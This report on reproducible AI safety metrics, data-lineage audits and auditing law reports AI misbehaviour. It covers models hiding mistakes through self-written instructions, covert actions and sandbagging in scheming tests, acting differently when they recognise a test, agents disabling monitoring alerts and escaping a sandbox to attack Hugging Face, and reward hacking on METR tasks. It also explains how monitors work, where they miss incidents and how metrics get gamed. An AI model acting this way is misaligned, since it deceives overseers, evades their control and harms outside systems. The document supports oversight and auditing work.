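# Reproducible safety metrics inside AI developers and independent audits of training-data lineage

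## What is proposed and what the words mean

Companies that build large AI models publish figures about how safe those models are, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses or the number of tests in which it deceived its user. A reader outside the company generally sees only the figure and a paragraph or two about the test. The company keeps the exact version of the model it tested, the test questions, the software that ran them and the data used to train the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or lets a reader judge whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

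Two proposals address this problem. Under the first, a developer would keep a set of safety metrics, each a number with a stated definition, numerator, denominator and method, so that another team with the same model, data, code and settings could recompute it within a stated margin. A safety dashboard is a standing set of these metrics that the developer updates as it trains and uses a model, and that managers or auditors can consult. Under the second proposal, people who gain nothing from the result would trace where a model's training data came from, what the developer filtered out or rewrote, and which other models produced some of the data.

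Rerunning a safety test and auditing the training data catch different faults. Suppose a developer reports that its model answers 90% of the questions on an honesty test truthfully, and an outside team reruns the test and also gets 90%. The developer reported its result correctly. But if the test questions and answers were in the training data, the model may have memorised them, and every rerun will give the same inflated score. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models and datasets, told a US advisory committee in *Policy Questions Blog 1* that without information about the data, even accurate-looking evaluations become much less reliable. Behaviour also has to be tested directly, because even a complete record of the data would not show how the finished model behaves.

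### How a large model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts step by step. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting model produces fluent, knowledgeable text but has no particular tendency to answer questions or to refuse them. Developers then fine-tune it on much smaller collections of example answers, written by people or other models, and preference data, in which someone has marked the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as fixing faulty code, and the training program adjusts it towards whatever a scoring program rewards.

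Throughout this process, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. A safety figure measured on one checkpoint may not hold for the next. Staff may also use a model inside the company well before its public release, and it can cause harm there. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May 2026 draft of a state law on AI safety, reflects both facts. It counts the computing power used for the original run together with that used for later fine-tuning and RL, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

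Each stage yields its own figures and its own records.

| Stage | Safety figures that can arise | Data records that can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Scores of successive checkpoints on tests of dangerous knowledge | Web crawls, licensed texts, the filters and their settings |
| Fine-tuning | Rates of refusal and of false or deceptive answers | Example answers, preference judgements, the people or models behind them |
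| Reinforcement learning | How often the model cheats the scoring program | Tasks, scoring programs, the model's own attempts |
| Internal use and release | Incidents, blocked actions, results of pre-release tests | Logs and user conversations that may feed the next model |

The model produces much of the data in the RL row during training, so a record of what the developer collected beforehand will not include it.

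### Three grades of reproducibility

ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, the rules that computing's main professional society uses to label published research, distinguishes three things that people conflate in everyday speech. For example, suppose a developer reports that its model refused 94 of 100 requests for help writing malware.

- *Repeatability*: the developer's own team puts the same 100 requests to the same checkpoint again and counts 93 refusals.
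- *Reproducibility*: an outside group receives the checkpoint, the requests, the grading rules and the harness (the software around the model, with its prompts, tools and limits), runs the whole thing and counts 92.
- *Replicability*: another outside group never sees the original requests. It writes 100 of its own, builds its own harness and counts 71.

In this case the published figure was accurately reported, and anyone with the materials could recompute it. But most readers would have concluded from it that the model refuses to help with malware, which turned out to be false. Reproducibility protects against misreporting, lost settings and lucky runs, but not against a badly chosen test, because the outsider reruns the same test.

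Even the lowest grade takes some work to reach, because language models usually pick their words partly by chance, and their answers are often marked by another language model that does the same. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) examines a tool that scores models for safety from 0 to 100. For an ordinary, safeguarded model, the score from a single run typically differed by 8.3 points from the score over ten runs. With nine runs the gap fell to 0.9 points, though part of that drop is automatic because the nine runs are among the ten. The single-run gap matters more, because the purchasing decisions that the tool supports depend on differences of 5 to 20 points, and at the lower end of that range a single run could put the wrong model ahead.

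An average can also look steadier than the verdicts behind it. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an AI judge graded the same answers twice under identical conditions. The total moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. The benchmark was general rather than safety-related, but the lesson applies wherever somebody acts on single verdicts, for example by pulling out the conversations in which a model supposedly lied. A stated margin of error for the total would be little help in judging how far to trust any one verdict.

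ACM swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* records, so older papers may use the words in the opposite senses from newer ones. The US National Academies define reproducibility as consistent results with the same data and methods, a definition that *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) quotes. It leaves out who repeats the work, which is the important part for safety metrics. The proposal needs ACM's current sense of "reproducibility", in which a different team uses the developer's own materials and gets the same result to a stated precision.

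An outsider who can reach a model only through its public service cannot normally meet that standard. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025), which set out to repeat published studies of commercial models in software engineering, found that its work fitted neither of ACM's upper grades, because the companies had since changed the models and the original researchers had left incomplete materials. Researchers can fix the second problem by keeping better records, but only the developer can fix the first, by keeping the old checkpoint and letting someone run it.

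### Lineage, audits and financial stakes

"Training-data transparency" often means a list of sources, such as web pages, licensed books and user conversations. Hugging Face proposed a slightly fuller legal minimum, under which developers would list the datasets behind a system, with their sizes and purposes, and the sources of those datasets, with the conditions under which they obtained each source. It also recommended showing which sources went into which dataset, and conceded that such minimal information would not be enough for full accountability. The idea builds on the older practice of dataset documentation. Developers write "datasheets" and "data statements" that describe what a dataset contains and whom it represents, and researchers add statistical summaries when a dataset is too large to read.

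Data lineage is the record of every source, filter, transformation and generating model between the raw data and a trained checkpoint. Suppose a developer takes a web crawl from a particular month and filters out pages about dangerous pathogens. It pretrains a model on the remainder, then fine-tunes it on answers generated by an earlier model. A list of sources would include the crawl and perhaps the synthetic answers. If the filter turns out to have skipped a tenth of the files, only the lineage can show which files those were, which checkpoints were trained on them, and whether the earlier model was trained on the same pages and passed on some of their content through its answers.

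In a lineage audit, the auditor works from a manifest, a list of the files used in a training stage with their versions, origins and hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor can therefore confirm that a file on disk is the one listed. If the developer left a file off the manifest, there is no entry to compare, so the auditor needs other evidence.

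People also confuse "audit" with "evaluation". An evaluation usually tests a model. Evaluators give it questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. Some evaluators also assess a company's safety procedures, so the two terms overlap. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Their version for leading AI developers depends on deep access to non-public information, and they sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. An outside laboratory that questions a model and writes up the answers is evaluating it. The laboratory begins to audit when it also reads the developer's logs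 to check whether the published refusal rate came from the checkpoint that the public received.

Lawmakers have so far used "audit" more narrowly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first US state to require independent yearly audits of the largest developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Auditors check whether developers comply with the law's own duties, which in the May draft concern catastrophic risk, published safety frameworks and reports, but not the origin of training data. California's new law on AI auditors covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An earlier, non-binding list in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, addressed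 lineage more clearly by recommending that auditors ask whether the data behind a system is of adequate provenance and quality.

An auditor has a financial stake in an audit if its equity, fees, other business or job prospects depend on what it concludes. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Illinois law bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's results. California's more detailed rules bar auditors from negotiating for a job with the company while they are auditing it. They also bar an audit firm from assigning anyone who, in the previous twelve months, held a responsible job at the company in the area under audit. California does not count reasonable pay for the audit as a forbidden interest by itself, though an auditor may well be hoping to be hired again the next year.

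### The precedent from accounting

Much of this vocabulary, and the hope behind it, comes from finance. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025), a reissue of a 2024 essay, tells the history. Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher who co-directs the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council. Before the crash of 1929, public companies could describe their finances more or less as they liked. Afterwards the American Institute of Accountants proposed "generally accepted accounting principles", drawn from methods that businesses already used to track their own money. The Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 then required companies to report truthfully, regularly and in a standard format, but left the details of the format to the accountants. In 1973 that task passed to a private non-profit body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board.

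O'Reilly concludes from the order of events that regulators should begin by standardizing the measurements developers already use to run their systems, which he distinguishes from test scores that serve as marketing. The foreword to the 2025 reissue adds that technology companies already have internal dashboards, which draw on logs and automatic measurements, so much of what disclosure requires already exists. But these dashboards track performance, security and data handling, and a company can monitor all of those closely without measuring how often its model deceives people.

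According to the same foreword, the rest has proved hard. The project struggled to find a standard language for so young a technology and made little progress at first. The comparison with accounting is weakest here. The accountants of the 1930s were standardizing practices that were centuries old, and two competent bookkeepers with the same invoices should reach nearly the same total. For AI, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that it remains notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what their makers intend. Reporting the results of such tests in a common format would make them easier to compare but not more meaningful.

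Standards and auditors did not end false accounts either. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by a group that campaigns for such audits, recalls that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed as a result. The group takes this as proof that auditors have a reputation to lose, but that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the books.

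### Confidentiality and self-reporting

Developers give two main reasons for withholding details. The data, methods and settings behind a model are commercial secrets that a competitor could copy. Some safety information is also dangerous, because a full account of how a safeguard works helps people get round it, and a detailed study of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon is partly a guide to making one. Brundage and colleagues want far more scrutiny than exists now, but they accept both points and call many of these details "legitimately confidential". A third argument, from the software industry's trade association BSA, appears in NTIA's review. BSA warned that if the law forced companies to publish their internal assessments, they would look less thoroughly and find fewer problems.

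The case against self-reporting starts with incentives. The company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also competing on capability, speed and market share. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. The engineers' association IEEE told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest". An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) draws a comparison with financial auditing, where public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit.

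Neither argument rests on much direct evidence from AI. BSA's warning is a prediction by an interested party. The distrust of self-reporting relies heavily on the record of other industries, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors at organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that test models and could expect work from an auditing regime. But the two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the developers' reasons are mainly reasons against publication, while the critics object that nobody independent checks. A developer can show its records to an auditor without publishing them, and the Illinois General Assembly's draft relies on that distinction. It would give the auditor unredacted documents, but let the developer require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies away. The public would get the auditor's report with sensitive parts redacted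 and, where secrecy allowed, a description of what the developer had removed and why.

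## What a safety dashboard for a training run would measure

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will study its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, specialises in testing models for deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. In plain terms they are:

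1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

Subversion here means that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, for instance by hiding its mistakes or weakening the software that monitors it. The claims are a good test of the idea of a safety dashboard because OpenAI would have to count something to support each of them.

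### The argument the figures would feed

Engineers would recognise the four claims as parts of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to the leading AI developers, on the principle that they should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to release.

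OpenAI took up the idea for training in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, several senior managers would review each case, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them could veto the run.

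Apollo's four claims would complement one another in such an argument. If training never rewarded subversion, there is less reason to expect it. Tests and the record of internal use then check for it in two settings. Finding none in either setting means little if nobody could have seen it, so the strength of that evidence depends on the fourth claim.

The September guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so Apollo's third claim falls outside them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model evades its overseers. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. These reviews would give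 the third claim a place in the argument if the reviewers ask for the figures.

### What would support or refute each claim

Reward is the most important measurement for the claim about training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see results from RL runs, including the reward for each attempt and the model's reasoning where available, and will be able to question intermediate checkpoints. Reviewers could compare the rewards for attempts in which a model cheated or hid something with those for honest attempts at the same tasks. The evidence supports the claim if subversive attempts are rare and score lower, and if later checkpoints are no more likely to act subversively than earlier ones. The claim fails if cheating was rewarded on even a small group of tasks, because RL strengthens whatever earns reward.

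OpenAI reported that, while it was training its GPT-5.6 series, several copies of the model wrote instructions into their task summaries to hide mistakes from the user, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In August 2026, OpenAI found an unreleased research model inserting unrelated instructions into summaries and counted 27 affected summaries. That count is hard to interpret without the total number of summaries and the rewards those attempts earned.

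Tests for subversion measure the percentage of trials in which a model behaves subversively. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests by OpenAI and Apollo for "covert actions", such as lying, withholding information or deliberately underperforming, across 26 set-ups. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that after training designed to discourage covert actions, the rate fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

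Those figures may be weaker support than they look, because some of the improvement may be good behaviour under observation. The models often reasoned that they were probably in a test, and the new training made such remarks more explicit. Covert actions rose when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and fell when they added them. The researchers also gave a model a hidden goal of sabotage and then applied the corrective training, which suppressed the goal but did not erase it, since hostile prompts could bring it back. That experiment suggests a useful control for Apollo's second claim, which is to check whether a set of tests can find a hidden goal that researchers planted on purpose. If it cannot, its clean result on an ordinary model deserves little weight.

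The third claim is the easiest to refute because it says that something never happened, so one confirmed case would disprove it. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI's agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts during two coding tasks. The company had no satisfying explanation yet. Whether this refutes the claim depends on which models and dates the assessment covers and on what counts as an attempt. An agent might turn off an alert to avoid being noticed or because the alert interfered with its task. If "subversion" requires proof of motive, few incidents will qualify. A count of actions is easier to reproduce, and reviewers can record their view of the motive separately.

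A dashboard should also count failed attempts. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, rightly objects that OpenAI's guidelines do not treat an attempt as an incident when a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. If a dashboard counts only successful attempts, its numbers will improve whenever the safeguards do, even if models are trying to get past them more often.

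To test the fourth claim, investigators need episodes in which other evidence, such as changed files or network records, already shows that a model misbehaved. They give a reader only the model's chain of thought and count how often the reader notices the misbehavior. If reviewers had found every episode by reading the chain of thought, it would seem to reveal misbehavior every time. The 2025 study gives some reason for doubt, because some models reasoned in opaque vocabulary of their own and some took covert actions while correctly citing the rules against them.

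### Candidate metrics

The metrics below would cover the four claims and most of the measurable parts of OpenAI's guidelines. The last column describes how a developer could improve each metric without improving safety.

| Metric | Definition | Numerator | Denominator | Source of data | Likely way of being gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-hacking rate | How often a model earns credit by cheating the scoring program | Successful attempts that reviewers judge to be cheating | All successful attempts in a random sample | RL transcripts and rewards | Reclassify doubtful cases as clever solutions |
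| Unauthorised actions, by severity | Actions beyond what the user or developer allowed | Confirmed actions at each severity grade | Agent sessions, in thousands | Agent transcripts, network logs | Grade incidents down; split long sessions into short ones |
| Monitor recall | Share of incidents that the monitor catches | Incidents flagged | All incidents in a test set, planted or real | Planted incidents, random checks of unflagged sessions | Plant only obvious incidents |
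| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless sessions that set off the monitor | Harmless sessions flagged | All harmless sessions | Human review of alerts | Make the monitor less sensitive, which lowers recall |
| Readability of the chain of thought | How often the reasoning reveals misbehaviour | Episodes that a reader of the reasoning alone identifies | Episodes confirmed by other evidence | Transcripts, file and network records | Choose episodes with unusually frank reasoning |
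| Evaluation awareness | How often a model recognises a test | Test runs in which it shows recognition | All test runs | Test transcripts | Count only explicit remarks |
| Dangerous-capability result | Skill at, say, hacking, against a level that triggers stricter safeguards | Tasks solved | Tasks attempted | Test logs and harness settings | Test with poor tools or little time; move the threshold |
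| Monitored share of internal use | How much internal activity the monitors cover | Sessions under monitoring | All internal sessions, including tests and training | Server records matched to monitor records | Leave a type of use out of the denominator |
| Incidents and time to disclosure | How many incidents occur and how soon the public hears | Incidents published within a stated number of days | All incidents above a stated severity | Incident files, publication dates | Start the clock late; call hard cases "under investigation" |
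| Waivers | Exceptions that managers grant to safety rules | Waivers granted | Decisions to which the rule applied | Approval records | Rewrite the rule so that nobody needs a waiver |

Several of these metrics have to be read together. A fall in unauthorised actions is good news if recall and coverage held steady, but readers can't interpret it if OpenAI changed the monitor in the same month. The dashboard should show the monitor version, checkpoint and harness beside each count, since a change of harness alone can shift a score. It should also record which other models learned from a checkpoint's output. OpenAI's guidelines call for this so that if a model turns out to be misaligned, staff can trace where the company used it to generate data or grade other models. These records would link each safety figure to a specific point in the training history.

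### What developers already publish

Developers publish some of these metrics, mostly as verdicts or isolated numbers. System cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, include some of Apollo Research's findings. Apollo's *Scheming research* summarises its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. A buyer can infer that Sol is probably no worse than its predecessors, but not how often any of them schemes. Apollo also tested Meta's Muse Spark in May for evaluation awareness, sabotage and several related tendencies. The covert-action rates for o3 and o4-mini are percentages, but they date from 2025 and describe models that OpenAI has since replaced.

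Results on dangerous capabilities are usually made public as a capability level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the level at which its policy requires the strictest safeguards. It then extended its strictest monitoring rule to all use of Astra involving tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A threshold should work this way, with a test result leading directly to a change in practice.

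OpenAI made the latest statement on monitoring coverage in November 2026. It said it monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment in which the model can use tools. This implies 100% coverage of one clearly described category, but "most" could mean 55% or 95% of settings overall.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* of 16 September 2026 also sets targets for disclosure. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, with no deadline for complex cases. Six reports came out with the framework. Financial Express lists discovery dates for them from 25 May to 9 August, so those cases waited between 38 and 114 days. They predate the targets, so they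 do not show whether OpenAI will meet them. The starting point also matters, because a delay measured from discovery leaves out any time before anyone noticed the incident. One of the disclosed incidents took place in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, about 11 months before the public heard of it.

Most readers would first want to know the rate of unauthorised actions, but OpenAI's reports can't be used to calculate it. They give only an incomplete count of incidents, with no total to divide it by. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI itself warned that the reports describe individual cases and are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs.

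### What a clean record can prove

Rare events would be hard to measure even with a perfect denominator. If a developer monitors 10,000 agent sessions and the monitor flags no incidents, the true rate could still be well above zero, so reporting "0%" on the dashboard could mislead readers.

Let *p* be the true share of sessions that contain an incident, *r* the monitor's recall and *n* the number of sessions. A session produces a flag with probability *rp*, so the chance that all *n* sessions pass without one is (1 − *rp*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

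(1 − *rp*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / (*rn*)

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. If the monitor catches 60% of incidents, the bound is 3 / (0.6 × 10,000), or 1 session in 2,000. At that rate, a company that runs a million sessions a month would have 500 incidents a month. To bring the bound down to one in a million with the same monitor, the company would need five million sessions without a flag.

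The answer depends heavily on recall, which is often the least certain number in the calculation.

| Assumed recall | Highest incident rate compatible with no flags in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 90% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 330 |
| Unknown | No bound |

If 60% is a guess and the truth is 10%, the real bound is six times worse than the published one. Measurement helps, but only in proportion to its size. Suppose testers plant ten incidents and the monitor catches six. The true recall could still be as low as 30%, at 95% confidence, and the cautious bound is then 1 in 1,000. With 60 caught out of 100, the lowest plausible recall rises to about 51% and the bound improves to roughly 1 in 1,700. (Combining two 95% limits in this way guarantees only 90% confidence overall, so a careful dashboard would state which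 it used.)

Planted incidents are limited to what the testers could imagine, so OpenAI also uses a method that depends less on imagination. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the company's monitoring system, lightweight classifiers first screen the model's internal activity, and a second model reviews whatever they flag. The second model also reviews a random 5% of the traffic that the classifiers pass as harmless. Suppose the classifiers catch 30 incidents in a month and the reviewer finds one more in the random sample. One in a 5% sample suggests about 20 missed incidents, so recall would be 30 out of 50, or 60%. But with only one find, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about one to 111, which puts recall between 21% and 97%. The method also doesn't count incidents that the reviewer misses.

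The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but one badly designed task may provoke the same behaviour in hundreds of them. A developer may also learn nothing from 10,000 sessions of routine coding about how a model behaves in a security test. Developers should calculate the bound separately for each type of work.

A monitor with high recall also raises more false alarms. At a true rate of 1 in 2,000, the 10,000 sessions contain about five incidents, of which the monitor catches three. If it also flags 1% of harmless sessions, staff must find those three among roughly 103 alerts. False alarms can also stop training runs, because OpenAI's August rules expected teams to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The dashboard should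 show recall and false alarms together because a team under deadline has reason to want a less sensitive monitor.

### The incident record and California's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day it signed with its four assessors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit centers on a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

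IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is self-reported, and nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims, which rest on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law.

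A dashboard would have made the figure of eighty incidents much easier to judge. Eighty in 100,000 sessions is 1 in 1,250, while eighty in 100 million is fewer than one in a million. Severity matters as much as the rate. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack over about two and a half days, yet it counts as one incident, the same as any minor escape on the list. Counting sessions instead would give about 700 for the same attack. Either method is defensible as long as the developer states in its definition which one it used.

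The monitored share of internal use would have given the clearest warning before the July attack, provided that the total included tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that the attack began during internal cybersecurity tests on which its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running. Recall would not have revealed this gap, because it measures how well a monitor works where it is switched on.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded events through its expanded monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, Diario TI reports. In the real attack, another 30 hours or more passed before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an attack it had already studied closely, and no independent validation has been published, so the result is a poor guide to how the monitors would handle something new. Better evidence comes from a real incident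 in September, when a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Each case gives only one detection time, though, and measuring recall would require knowing what the monitors missed.

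The record looks worst on disclosure. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. The reasons for delay differ. OpenAI officials knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site but decided not to publish this, on the grounds that it was not a security incident. The monitors may have worked well in that case, and the takeover went undisclosed because of how the company defined an incident. A dashboard should separate incidents that outsiders found first from those the company knew about and withheld, because outside discoveries cast doubt on the share of incidents the monitors catch, while withheld incidents cast doubt on the reporting rule.

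OpenAI replied to the suit that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published since July, its stronger safeguards and its new reporting framework, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The reply has some merit. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported similar incidents months after they happened. A company that monitors everything will find more incidents than one that monitors little, so a raw count makes the more careful company look worse.

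But the reply cannot settle whether OpenAI's record is better or worse than its rivals', because that comparison needs common definitions, coverage and denominators, which nobody outside the companies has. Bonta alleges that the true extent of the danger is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency. OpenAI's own warning about its six reports supports him on the narrow point that outsiders cannot work out a rate from what the company has published.

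### When a figure becomes a target

A safety dashboard would be vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people are rewarded for moving it. OpenAI's guidelines would make senior managers answerable for the safety case and for the response to incidents, partly through their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but also to prefer a narrow definition of "incident". Legal penalties can add to the pressure. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so how a company counts incidents could one day affect what it owes.

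A model can also learn to game a safety metric without anyone at the company intending it. If developers train a model against the same tests they report, it may learn to do well on those tests in particular. If a scoring program penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers keep the chain of thought hidden from automated graders and set limits on evaluation awareness beyond which a training run cannot proceed.

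Setting those limits is a separate problem. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticised earlier company policies for choosing numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. She also judged such measures by their validity, meaning whether they measure what they are supposed to. Gaming a metric mostly reduces its validity, and the resulting figure can still be fully reproducible.

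One remedy is to hold some tests back, so that neither the developer nor the model can prepare for them. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies came close to this in early summer 2025, when each ran its in-house tests on the other's public models. The exercise shows that rivals can test each other's models, but a dashboard for a training run needs the same check on unreleased checkpoints. Held-out tests also become less useful as their contents become known, and they do not solve evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise an unfamiliar test as a test.

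Rotating the measures makes it harder to optimise for any one of them, but it also makes results harder to compare over time. If the reward-hacking test changes every quarter, nobody can tell whether a lower rate means less reward hacking or an easier test. The usual compromise is to keep a fixed core of measures, change the rest, and run both the old and new versions on the same checkpoint whenever a test changes. This takes more computing time, and developers can still optimise for the fixed core.

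Raw logs would be the most useful, because they let an auditor recount with different definitions. If a company grades an incident as minor, the auditor can read the transcript and grade it again. If the company left security tests out of the denominator, the auditor may find the omission in server records. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts in write-once form, so that nobody can tamper with them later. Like a manifest, write-once storage cannot show what the company left out, so the auditor also needs an independent record of how much computing took place to compare with the transcripts.

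## Why one model can get several scores on the same test

In June 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. From one set of runs, METR (2026) calculated that the model could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

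### The 50% time horizon

METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that a program can score them. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it relies largely on experts' estimates.

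The model attempts each of about 230 tasks several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results. In a March post on its statistical choices, METR (2026) gives the formula:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Under this formula, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β. Suppose *h* is two hours and β is 1. The odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 30-minute task and 1 to 4, or 20%, on an eight-hour task. The fitting program searches for the *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives each task less weight if the task belongs to a large family of similar ones.

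Because METR calculates the horizon from a curve fitted to all the tasks, results on very easy tasks can change it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR replaced the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the horizon fell to nine hours. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks whose details are public cut the same model's horizon to just over seven hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

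Such choices have less effect on how fast time horizons grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, while their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analyst could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the results.

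### Three ways to score a cheat

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model gains credit by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

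| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

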